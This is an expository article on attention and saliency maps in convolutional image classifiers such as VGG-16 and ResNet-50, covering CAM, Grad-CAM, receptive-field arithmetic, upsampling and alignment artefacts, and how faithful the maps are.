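# Attention maps as explanations in convolutional vision models: resolution across layers and the limits of the maps

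## What an attention map is and how a convolutional network produces one

An attention map is a grid of numbers laid over an image, one for each location. People read each number as a measure of how much a vision model relied on that location. The map is usually shown as a heatmap next to the model's answer, such as a photograph of a dog with a red patch over its head. People want these maps because the model's own workings are nearly unreadable. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier from 2014, uses about 138 million learned numbers to classify a photograph, and nobody can check why it gave an answer by reading through them.

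VGG-16 is a convolutional network, the kind of model that became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012. A convolutional network processes an image as a series of grids, and an attention map uses one of those grids.

### One image through one classifier

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced VGG-16 in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. The network's layout is regular enough to follow from input to output. It takes a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and produces a score for each of 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog.

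The network receives the photograph as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. The first layer then performs a convolution. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains this operation. A small block of weights, the kernel, slides across the input, and at each stop the network multiplies every weight by the value underneath it and adds up the products. A VGG-16 kernel covers 3 × 3 positions, so with three channels each stop takes 27 multiplications and produces one number. The kernel moves one pixel at a time, and a border of zeros around the image allows it to cover the edges too, so the results fill a new 224 × 224 grid. The network then sets negative results to zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

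The new grid is called a feature map. Because the kernel applies the same 27 weights at every position, the feature map records where one pattern appears in the image and how strongly. The first layer has 64 kernels, so it produces 64 feature maps, which become the input channels of the next layer. Each position in a layer's grid is called a cell and holds one value per channel, so a cell in the first layer's output holds 64 numbers about the same small area of the image.

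A pooling layer follows two such layers. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each channel from a block of 2 × 2 cells, then moves two cells to the next block. The length of that move is the stride, and a stride of two halves the grid's height and width. A convolution can shrink the grid in the same way if its kernel skips positions. Both are forms of downsampling, which VGG-16 does five times while the number of channels grows.

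| Convolutional layers of VGG-16 | Grid | Cells | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 64 |
| 3–4 | 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 128 |
| 5–7 | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 256 |
| 8–10 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 512 |
| 11–13 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 512 |

The fifth pooling leaves a 7 × 7 grid holding 25,088 numbers, which go into three fully connected layers. In each of these layers, every output depends on every input, so from there on the values no longer correspond to particular places in the image. The last layer produces the 1,000 class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one. Training on 1.3 million labelled photographs sets all the weights, and so determines which patterns the network detects.

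In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined which patterns a shallower network, with five convolutional layers, had learned to detect. For a given feature map, they found the nine strongest responses across a set of test photographs, then ran the layers in reverse to reconstruct the pixel pattern behind each response. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges between colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. One layer-5 map, however, responded to grass in the background, which became clear only from the reconstructions because its nine image patches seemed to have little in common.

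*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) criticizes this kind of evidence because researchers usually interpret it by looking at the pictures and deciding what they see. The shift from edges towards objects is clear enough to accept despite this weakness, but a label like "dog-face detector" for a single feature map is less reliable.

### Attention inside the network and maps made afterwards

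Researchers use "attention map" for two different things. *Learn To Pay Attention* (Jetley, Lord and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attention weights that a network learns together with its other parameters from maps computed by analysing a network after training. Changing the learned weights can change the network's output because they are part of its computation, whereas computing a map after training doesn't affect the output.

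Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019) write down the general form of trained attention in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*. A small sub-network computes a score $s_i$ for each cell $i$. A further function turns the score into a weight $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies every channel's value at that cell by the weight:

$$g_i = a_i \, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of channel values at cell $i$, and $g_i$ is the weighted list passed to the rest of the network. The grid of weights $a_i$ is the attention map. The sub-network can be tiny. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) describes a version in which a convolution produces a single-channel grid of scores.

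Two functions are common for turning scores into weights. The softmax divides each cell's exponentiated score by the total over all cells $j$, and the sigmoid treats each cell alone:

$$\text{softmax:}\quad a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)} \qquad\qquad \text{sigmoid:}\quad a_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-s_i)}$$

The choice between softmax and sigmoid affects how to read the map's values. Softmax weights add up to one over the whole grid, so one cell can gain only if others lose, and an even spread over a 14 × 14 grid gives each cell about 0.005. A weight of 0.3 is therefore very high in a softmax map of this size. It would be unremarkable in a sigmoid map, where the weights have no fixed sum and all 196 could be 0.9.

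Some forms of attention don't produce a map. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, distinguish spatial attention, which weights locations, from channel attention, which gives each channel a single weight for the whole image and so has no weights for individual locations to map.

*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) points out that trained attention has to be built in before training, so it is no help with a network that already exists. The designer must also choose which layer to attach it to, and that choice can affect how well the network performs. *Deep Learning for Predicting Progression of Patellofemoral Osteoarthritis* (2023), a study of knee X-rays, still preferred trained attention, partly because maps made afterwards have no effect on the network's parameters. That is true, but having the attention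 weights inside the computation does not show that they explain the network's answer any better.

For a network without built-in attention, an attention map is computed from the feature maps. The simplest method, which Lai and colleagues use as a baseline, sums the squared values of all channels at each cell. The result shows where a layer is active, but it is the same for every class, and an active region may not be relevant to the classification. In one photograph of a car that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but when they slid a grey square over the picture, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A map meant to explain the answer "car" has to weight each feature map by how much it matters for that class.

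Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) found a neat way to do so in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Their class activation map, or CAM, needs a network that ends in a particular way: right after the last convolutional layer, it replaces each feature map by its average, and each class score is a weighted sum of those averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $N$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the learned weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant term, the score $S^c$ for class $c$ is

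$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the same sum in a different order, and its inner part is the map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The class score is the average of the class activation map. Take a toy grid of four cells with two feature maps, one for dog faces with the values 0, 3, 0, 1 and one for grass with the values 0, 0, 2, 2. If the weights for "dog" are 2 and −1, the class activation map is 0, 6, −2, 0, and its average, 1, is the score for "dog". The map therefore accounts for the whole score, which is rare in this field. Most networks do not compute their class scores this way, so they must be modified first. VGG-16, for example, needs its fully connected layers removed and further training. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, such a change to a VGG network raised the share of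 wrong first guesses from 31.2% to 33.4%.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed that restriction with *Grad-CAM*, which takes its weights from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the class score would change if one value inside the network changed slightly, and the backward pass that networks already use in training computes it cheaply. Let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$ before the final softmax. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all cells of a feature map to get that map's weight $\alpha^c_k$, and then forms the weighted sum:

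$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

$L^c_{ij}$ is the finished map. The ReLU sets negative cells to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence for the class. In the toy example the −2 would become zero, and the average of the map would no longer match the score. On the kind of network that CAM needs, the gradients give CAM's weights, up to a constant factor. On any other network the weights are approximate, because Grad-CAM treats everything after the chosen layer as if it were linear near this one image.

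Grad-CAM works on a trained network without retraining. Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) note in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* that it can be applied at any layer. The usual choice is the last convolutional layer, which Selvaraju and colleagues expected to offer the best compromise between semantic content and spatial detail. In VGG-16, the map from this layer is 14 × 14.

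### From a grid of numbers to a coloured picture

Before displaying the 14 × 14 map as a heatmap, the software rescales its values, typically so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. *Transfer Learning with Deep Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) for Pneumonia Detection* (2020), which displays the activations of several networks on chest X-rays, does this because the raw values can span different ranges. Rescaling can mislead a reader who forgets about it, because the strongest cell gets the strongest colour whether its original value was large or tiny. Two heatmaps side by side therefore cannot show which of the two classes had more evidence behind it.

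The software then upsamples the map, which means enlarging it to the size of the image. A common method is bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a blend of the nearest cells. For VGG-16, this stretches 196 numbers over 50,176 pixels, or 256 pixels per number. The software then applies a colour scale and lays the result half-transparent over the photograph. Red usually marks the important regions and blue the unimportant ones, but in the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red means strong evidence in some panels and blue does in others.

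Interpolation smooths away the squares of the original grid, leaving a soft blob that looks as if it had been measured pixel by pixel. When the red fades out exactly along a dog's ear, a reader cannot tell from the picture that the ear fits inside a single grid cell and that interpolation produced the edge of the red area.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that stamps a small mark in the corner of each image. A classifier trained on the hospital's X-rays can do well at detecting pneumonia by using the mark. An accurate attention map for this classifier would highlight the corner, which would look wrong to a doctor because pneumonia is in the lungs. A map highlighting the left lung would look right to the doctor but misrepresent which part of the image the classifier used.

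The accurate map is faithful, meaning that it matches what influenced the model's output, while the map over the lung is plausible, meaning that it matches what a person expects to see highlighted. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which is about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they knew how the model worked they would not need one. People's approval of an explanation therefore measures its plausibility. By the same reasoning, the agreement that Lai and colleagues measure between attention maps and records of where people looked is closer to plausibility, though it may be useful for other purposes.

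Trained attention also has to be tested for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful or not.

The X-ray classifier is invented, but Selvaraju and colleagues built a real one much like it. They trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same search but got only 82% right on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added more male nurses and female doctors, keeping the total number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test. The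 improvement is decent evidence that the maps had highlighted something the model used. The maps showed only where in the image to look, though, and the researchers had to count the men and women in the training pictures to work out that the problem was gender.

Anyone who relies on an attention map therefore needs to know how fine the map can be and whether it shows what the model used. Zhou and colleagues used class activation maps to draw boxes around objects. The original GoogLeNet, another classifier from 2014, has a final grid of 7 × 7 and failed on 49.3% of images even with five guesses. A version shortened to end at a 14 × 14 grid failed on 43.0%, although it was slightly worse at classification. Zhou and colleagues attributed the difference to the coarse grid, which is likely, but the shortened network also had an extra convolutional layer and further training. A finer grid does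 not by itself make a map more faithful. A 7 × 7 map can put the X-ray classifier's evidence in the correct corner, while a map sharp enough to trace every rib can still be wrong about that evidence.

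## How downsampling and upsampling limit the detail of a map

Two distances limit how precisely an attention map can locate anything. One is the spacing between neighbouring cells, measured in input pixels, and the other is the width of the input region that can affect one cell. Both follow from the kernel sizes and strides of the layers, so they can be calculated without running the network.

### Spacing and receptive field

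In the input image, neighbouring positions are one pixel apart, so $d_0 = 1$. In a layer $l$ with stride $S_l$, moving one cell to the right means moving the kernel $S_l$ cells to the right in the previous grid, where the cells are already $d_{l-1}$ pixels apart. The spacing therefore multiplies by the stride:

$$d_l = S_l \, d_{l-1}$$

The region of the image that can affect a cell is its receptive field. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that it can be larger than the image itself. A kernel of size $K_l$ covers $K_l$ cells in a row, and the first and last of these are $(K_l - 1)\,d_{l-1}$ pixels apart. Each of them has its own receptive field, $r_{l-1}$ pixels wide, so the combined region has the width

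$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (K_l - 1)\, d_{l-1}, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) solve this recurrence in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The solution is a sum over all layers, where each layer contributes its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. A larger stride in an early layer therefore increases the contribution of every later layer.

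VGG-16 begins with two 3 × 3 convolutions of stride one, which widen the receptive field from 1 pixel to 3 and then to 5. The first 2 × 2 pooling adds one pixel and doubles the spacing between neighboring positions in the feature map, measured in input pixels, so each of the next two convolutions adds four pixels instead of two. In the fifth group of convolutions, the spacing is 16 pixels and each convolution adds 32.

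The table below shows the results of this arithmetic at successive layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 with shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. In VGG-16, Grad-CAM normally uses conv5_3, the third convolution in the fifth group.

| Layer | Grid | Spacing (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv1_2 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 |
| VGG-16, conv2_2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 |
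| VGG-16, conv3_3 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 |
| VGG-16, conv4_3 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 |
| VGG-16, conv5_3 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 7 × 7 | 32 | 212 |
| ResNet-50, first convolution | 112 × 112 | 2 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, end of stage 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 35 |
| ResNet-50, end of stage 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 99 |
| ResNet-50, end of stage 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 291 |
| ResNet-50, end of stage 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 483 |

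Cells in late layers are coarse: each cell of conv5_3 covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist who needs to judge the irregular border of a mole. A map that marks only the general area of the mole doesn't help with that.

The cell's value depends on a square of 196 × 196 pixels, which is 150 times the area of the block and about three quarters of the whole image. The squares for two side-by-side cells share 180 of their 196 columns of pixels, and a pixel in the middle of the image can affect 144 of the map's 196 cells. So when a red cell is next to a blue one, both values come from nearly the same pixels, and the evidence behind the red one may lie well outside its block.

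Trained attention has the same limitation, because each weight at conv5_3 multiplies values that already mix information from a square 196 pixels wide. A high weight shows which cell the network emphasized, but not which pixels in that square determined the cell's values.

Near the border, part of the receptive field falls on the zeros around the image, so the corner cell of conv5_3 depends on only 106 × 106 real pixels. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) takes this into account and reports that a cell in VGG-16's final 7 × 7 grid can depend on 52.5% of the image, averaged over all the cells. For most of the deeper networks in the paper, the figure was 100%.

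### The pixels that count most

The receptive field is an upper bound on the area that can influence a cell, because it includes every pixel that could have any influence. Pixels near its centre have many more routes to the cell than pixels at its edge. With three 3 × 3 convolutions, stride one and all weights equal to one, the seven pixels of the receptive field along one dimension have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the cell. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one.

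Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that with more layers this pattern approaches a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. For $n$ layers with kernel size $K$ and equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,(K^2-1)}{12}}$$

With fifteen 3 × 3 layers, the bell curve of pixel influence has a standard deviation of about 3.2 pixels, while the receptive field is 31 pixels wide. The curve widens with the square root of the number of layers while the receptive field widens linearly, so the influential part becomes a smaller fraction of the field as layers are added. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. Their proof that the curve is Gaussian covers simplified networks without ReLU, but in simulations with ReLU the shape was still close to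 Gaussian.

They also measured a real network, which they trained to label street scenes. Its receptive field was 505 pixels wide. Training made the cells less local by widening the effective receptive field from about 100 pixels to about 150.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, also measured receptive fields smaller than the theoretical ones. They chose the images that activated a feature map most, covered each one with a small random patch at about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much the response changed. In the last pooling layer, the theoretical width was 195 pixels, but the measured width averaged 72 in a network trained on scenes and 70 in one trained on objects. In the first pooling layer, the theoretical width was 19 pixels and the measured width was 18.

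The effective receptive field makes late maps somewhat more believable than the table suggests. However, the 150 pixels in the street-scene network still span more than nine cells, and the 70 pixels in the networks that Zhou and colleagues measured span about two. These figures are also averages, and Luo and colleagues measured the effect of very small changes to a pixel, so something large and striking near the edge of the receptive field can still matter in a particular photograph.

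### Enlarging the map

The simplest way to upsample a map is nearest-neighbour enlargement, which gives each pixel the value of the map cell that covers it. A 7 × 7 map becomes 49 squares of uniform value, each 32 pixels wide. The result is ugly, but the viewer can see the grid.

Bilinear interpolation blends the four nearest cells and gives closer ones more weight. Suppose that one cell in the interior of a 7 × 7 map has the value 1 and all the others have 0. At a point $x$ pixels across and $y$ pixels down from the centre of that cell, the enlarged map has the value

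$$v(x,y) = \max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{|x|}{32}\Big)\cdot\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{|y|}{32}\Big)$$

This is a tent, 64 pixels wide at its base, that covers four times the area of the cell. The formula does not include the object's position, so the tent peaks in the middle of the cell wherever the object is. If the network responded to a bird 10 pixels wide in the top left corner of the cell, the bird's center would be 11 pixels from the peak both horizontally and vertically and would get a value of 0.43. The peak itself would fall on the background, so it would be wrong to read it as the most important spot.

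Some software instead stretches the grid so that the centres of the outermost cells lie on the image border. The tent is then about 74 pixels wide, and the outermost peaks move by about 16 pixels, so two programs can draw visibly different heatmaps from the same values.

Bicubic interpolation blends sixteen cells and looks even smoother, but it can produce values outside the original map's range. Carmichael and colleagues object that it gives non-experts a false impression of pixel-level detail. Learned upsamplers such as *JAFAR* (2025) produce sharper edges.

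ProtoTree, a classifier that compares cells with stored examples of object parts, displays its evidence much like the single hot cell above. It keeps only the cell that best matches the example, sets the others to zero, enlarges the grid with cubic interpolation and crops the photograph to the brightest area. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested these crops on photographs of birds. In 51.9% of the crops from test images, the bird covered less than 5% of the crop, which made it look as if the classifier had matched the background. When they instead used prototype relevance propagation to trace the same cell's value back through the layers to individual pixels, the share of such crops fell to 0.5%.

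The 0.5% figure is reliable only if the tracing method is, and Carmichael and colleagues found a ResNet-50 on which that method did no better than plain enlargement. But Xu-Darme and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they blackened up to 2% of the image, starting with the pixels that the enlarged map ranked highest. On average, the match score kept 95% of its original value. It kept 98% when they blackened random pixels and 65% when they blackened the pixels chosen by relevance propagation. The enlarged maps were therefore barely better than chance at finding the pixels that mattered to that cell.

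Carmichael and colleagues propose instead to draw the map by painting each cell's value over its entire receptive field and keeping the highest value wherever fields overlap. To test this, they filled an image with random pixels, restored the real ones in the order given by the map, and counted how many it took to recover the original match score. For a VGG-16 cut off after the fourth pooling, the painted map needed 7.0% of the pixels and the map enlarged by bicubic interpolation needed 35.5%. With the fifth pooling included, the figures were 32.0% and 55.5%.

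Painting each cell's receptive field is the more accurate method, but it becomes less useful as the receptive fields get larger. The central cell of VGG-16's 7 × 7 grid would colour a square 212 pixels wide, or 90% of the image. That square correctly shows what the cell could depend on, but it gives almost no information about where the object is. Carmichael and colleagues therefore shorten the network to make the receptive fields small enough to be worth painting.

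### Cells drawn in the wrong place

In VGG-16, each block is centred on its cell's receptive field because the network pads the edges of every grid with zeros before a convolution. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, consider unpadded convolutions, which are common in programs that learn to play video games. When the kernel of such a convolution is larger than its stride, neighbouring windows overlap and the enlarged map no longer lines up with the image.

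Call the kernel size $K$, the stride $S$ and the width of the image $W$. Number the cells from zero, and let $\ell$ be the position of an object inside the window of cell $m$. Pham and Cangelosi give the horizontal displacement between the object and its place on the enlarged map as

$$\Delta = mS\left(1-\frac{1}{1+\frac{S-K}{W}}\right)+\ell\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\frac{S-K}{W}}\right)$$

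The formula is easier to follow with one abbreviation. Enlargement divides the width of the image equally among the cells, and each gets a block of width $B = S/\big(1+\frac{S-K}{W}\big)$. The displacement is then

$$\Delta = m\,(S-B) + \ell\,\Big(1-\frac{B}{K}\Big)$$

The term with $m$ arises because the window of cell $m$ begins at pixel $mS$ but its block begins at $mB$, a gap that grows with each cell. The other term arises because the enlargement squeezes a window of width $K$ into a block of width $B$. If the stride equals the kernel size, $B$ equals both and the displacement is zero.

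A convolution with a kernel of 8 and a stride of 4 turns an image 84 pixels wide into a map 20 cells wide, and upsampling stretches each cell into a block 4.2 pixels wide. An object then appears $-0.2m + 0.475\,\ell$ pixels too far to the left, where $m$ is the cell's index, counted from 0, and $\ell$ is the object's distance in pixels from the left edge of that cell's window. Negative values mean a shift to the right. An object at the right end of the first window appears 3.8 pixels too far to the left, and one at the left end of the last window appears 3.8 pixels too far to the right.

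Errors of a few pixels add up with depth. A stack of convolutions without padding has the same geometry as a single convolution whose kernel size is the stack's receptive field and whose stride is its final spacing. The classic network for Atari games has kernels of 8, 4 and 3 with strides of 4, 2 and 1, which give a receptive field of 36 pixels, a spacing of 8 and a 7 × 7 grid. When the map is enlarged to the 84-pixel width of the screen, each cell becomes a block 12 pixels wide. The receptive field of the first cell is centred 18 pixels from the left edge, but the enlarged map puts the cell at 6. The last cell is off by the same 12 pixels in the other direction, so the map is stretched outwards by one cell at each side.

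Overlap also causes what Pham and Cangelosi call the one-to-many problem. With a kernel of 8 and a stride of 4, almost every pixel lies in four windows, so one ball on the screen can activate four cells. They designed a game-playing agent with non-overlapping kernels, and its maps fit the objects more closely. But their claim that such kernels fully preserve spatial information is too strong. Even with zero displacement, when the block and the window coincide, the map does not show where in the window the object was.

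Zero padding does not always solve the alignment problem. In ResNets, some 3 × 3 convolutions have a stride of two. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that with images of 224 pixels, these kernels use the zeros on the left and at the top but never reach those on the right and at the bottom. According to the values Araujo and colleagues list for ResNet-50, the receptive fields are centred at pixels 2, 34, 66 and so on, whereas ordinary upsampling centres the blocks at 15.5, 47.5 and 79.5. The heatmap is therefore 13.5 pixels too far to the right and too far down, nearly half a cell.

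Training may partly compensate for this, since Alsallakh and colleagues found lopsided kernels next to the downsampling layers. They retrained the networks on images enlarged to 225 pixels, a size at which the kernels use the padding zeros evenly. The kernels became more symmetrical, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.65% to 76.01%.

Downsampling can leave visible patterns in maps from methods that trace a result back to the input pixels. A stride of two keeps only every second value, and fine detail that falls between the kept values can turn into a false coarse pattern. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) attributes the grid-like marks on explanation maps from B-cos networks, which compute a contribution for each pixel, to this effect. A kernel larger than the stride adds a checkerboard, because some pixels lie in more windows than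 others. VGG-16 avoids the checkerboard because its 2 × 2 pooling window moves two cells at a time.

*Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) compares human attention with Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. The researchers asked 25 people to classify photographs of scenes, recorded where they looked, and had them outline the important areas. The photographs were 1024 × 1024 pixels, but the network received them shrunk to 224 × 224 and produced maps of 14 × 14 cells. The researchers enlarged these maps to 1024 × 1024 with bilinear interpolation, so each cell was 73 pixels wide and represented about 5,350 pixels of the photograph.

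In one of their two comparisons, Müller and colleagues kept only the top 5% of the network's map and of the human map, and measured how much the two areas overlapped. In the network's map, 5% is the area of about ten grid cells, so most of the outline came from interpolation. If both areas were squares in exactly the same place, the overlap would be 1. Shifting one square by half a cell both horizontally and vertically would lower the overlap to 0.71, even if the person and the network relied on the same parts of the image. For images of this size, the standard ResNet-152 ends in a 7 × 7 grid, where the top 5% would be the area of fewer than three cells.

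Müller and colleagues also noticed that Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower parts of lighthouses and windmills, while people preferred the upper parts. A misaligned ResNet grid would shift the maps downward and may have contributed, or the network may really have relied on the lower parts. Their other comparison correlates the complete maps without a cut-off, so it is less sensitive to the exact outline, but it uses the same enlarged grid.

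### Why designers accept a coarse grid

A network that never shrank its grid would avoid most of these problems but would require far more computation. One convolution in the fifth group of VGG-16 takes about 460 million multiplications on its 14 × 14 grid. On a 224 × 224 grid, the same layer would take 118 billion, more than seven times as many as the entire VGG-16 network takes now. Trained attention also takes less computation on a small grid, because the network has fewer cells to score.

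Downsampling also gives each cell more context. Without it, each 3 × 3 convolution adds only two pixels to the width of the receptive field, so reaching the 196 pixels of conv5_3 would take 98 layers instead of 13 convolutions and four poolings. The added context seems to improve accuracy. Across a dozen well-known networks, Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the receptive field. They only conjecture that large receptive fields are necessary, because the networks with larger fields were usually also deeper and better designed in other ways. The bird classifiers of Carmichael and colleagues fit the pattern. A VGG-16 cut after the fourth pooling was 76.4% accurate, and one cut after the fifth was 79.8% accurate. The longer network also had three more convolutions, so the gain is not due to context alone.

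Dilated convolution is another way to get context. It spreads the weights of a kernel apart, so a 3 × 3 kernel can span 5 × 5 cells or more without shrinking the grid. Luo and colleagues found that it enlarges the effective receptive field considerably, as downsampling does. Keeping the fine grid requires more computation than working on a downsampled one.

The remaining reason for downsampling is tolerance to small shifts. A classifier should give the same answer when a dog moves two pixels to the left. Max pooling helps because its output stays the same when the strongest response moves within a block of 2 × 2 cells. The tolerance is far from perfect, since the output does change when that response crosses into the next block. Networks can also fail for other reasons when an object moves. Alsallakh and colleagues examined a traffic-light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score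 of only 7%, but detected it with a high score when they shifted the image up or down. They traced the failure to the zeros around the grids.

Where pooling provides tolerance to shifts in position, it does so by discarding information about position. If a response at any of four positions produces the same output, no method of enlarging the feature map can recover which position it came from.

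## Attention modules trained at several depths of one network

Pooling permanently discards positions, so a map keeps more detail if the network computes it before pooling. Jetley and colleagues therefore attached trained attention to three layers of a VGG network and let the classifier use only the attention-weighted features. Soon afterwards, a group working on medical scans used a late, coarse layer to weight the cells of an earlier, finer one. Showing trained attention from several depths as a row of heatmaps goes back largely to these two designs.

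### Scoring every cell against the whole image

The network of Jetley and colleagues has 15 convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The first fully connected layer outputs a single list of numbers, $g$, that summarizes the whole image. An ordinary VGG would classify the image from $g$. Here the network instead returns to the grids of layers 7, 10 and 13 and gives every cell a score. With $\ell_i$ for the list of channel values at cell $i$, the researchers tried two ways of scoring:

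$$\text{learned score:}\quad c_i = \langle u,\ \ell_i + g\rangle \qquad\qquad \text{dot product:}\quad c_i = \langle \ell_i,\ g\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The list $u$ consists of weights that the network learns in training and then applies to every image. A softmax over the grid turns the scores into attention weights $a_i$, and the network uses them to average the cells:

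$$g_a = \sum_i a_i\, \ell_i$$

The classifier receives only this average, or the concatenated averages if several layers have attention. A cell with a weight near zero therefore contributes almost nothing through that layer's average. Few other attention maps are connected so directly to the output.

The learned score splits into $\langle u, \ell_i\rangle + \langle u, g\rangle$. The second term is the same for every cell, so the softmax cancels it, and the summary of the image, $g$, has no effect on the map. Jetley and colleagues replaced $g$ with one from a different picture of the same kind of object, and the map did not change. They attributed this to the values in $g$ being very small, but the formula shows it would happen whatever their size. With the dot product, the same swap moved attention towards places that resembled the object in the other picture.

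A map from the learned score is therefore the output of one fixed detector applied to every cell of every image. The researchers suggest that $u$ captures a general idea of what an object looks like. Such a map cannot show why the network chose "horse" over "dog", because it contains nothing specific to either class. The learned score nevertheless gave the lowest error rates, and the researchers used it for most of their experiments.

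### Postponing the pooling

Jetley and colleagues expected attention to work best in late layers, because the classifier can use a cell's features directly only when they are nearly ready for classification. But late layers have coarse grids, and the researchers also wanted several grid sizes, since different details of a class are easier to detect at different scales. They therefore moved the first two pooling steps to near the end of the network, placing each after an extra convolutional layer. They then attached attention just before the pooling steps they had not moved.

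The CIFAR photographs they trained on are only 32 pixels wide. The table applies the arithmetic of spacing and receptive fields to these images.

| Layer | Grid, standard VGG | Grid, pooling postponed | Receptive field, standard VGG (pixels) | Receptive field, pooling postponed (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 × 8 | 32 × 32 | 40 | 15 |
| 10 | 4 × 4 | 16 × 16 | 92 | 28 |
| 13 | 2 × 2 | 8 × 8 | 196 | 54 |

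Postponing the pooling makes the maps more precise, because the grids are finer and the receptive fields smaller, though layer 13 still has a receptive field wider than the whole photograph. Layers 5 to 13 also need 16 times as many multiplications, which is practical for tiny images.

### What each depth highlighted

In one photograph, the layer 7 map highlighted the surrounding rocky mountain, the layer 10 map a harness and climbing equipment, and the layer 13 map the central object. In a picture of a bar, a lower-level map highlighted a stack of wine bottles. A network with attention at layers 10 and 13, trained to distinguish 200 bird species, attended to eyes and beaks at layer 10 and to plumage and feet at layer 13.

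These descriptions come from a handful of sample pictures, and the birds fit the pattern of surroundings, parts and whole object only loosely. The receptive fields, 28 and 54 pixels in bird pictures 80 pixels wide, would explain a split between small and large parts, but a bird's feet are hardly larger than its beak. The mountain at layer 7 could also be an instance of the scatter common in maps from early layers.

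The error rates give a firmer idea of what each level of attention added. All the attention networks below use the learned score.

| Attention at layers | Error on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Error on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard VGG) | 7.77% | 30.62% |
| 13 | 5.67% | 23.70% |
| 10 and 13 | 5.23% | 23.19% |
| 7, 10 and 13 | 6.34% | 22.97% |

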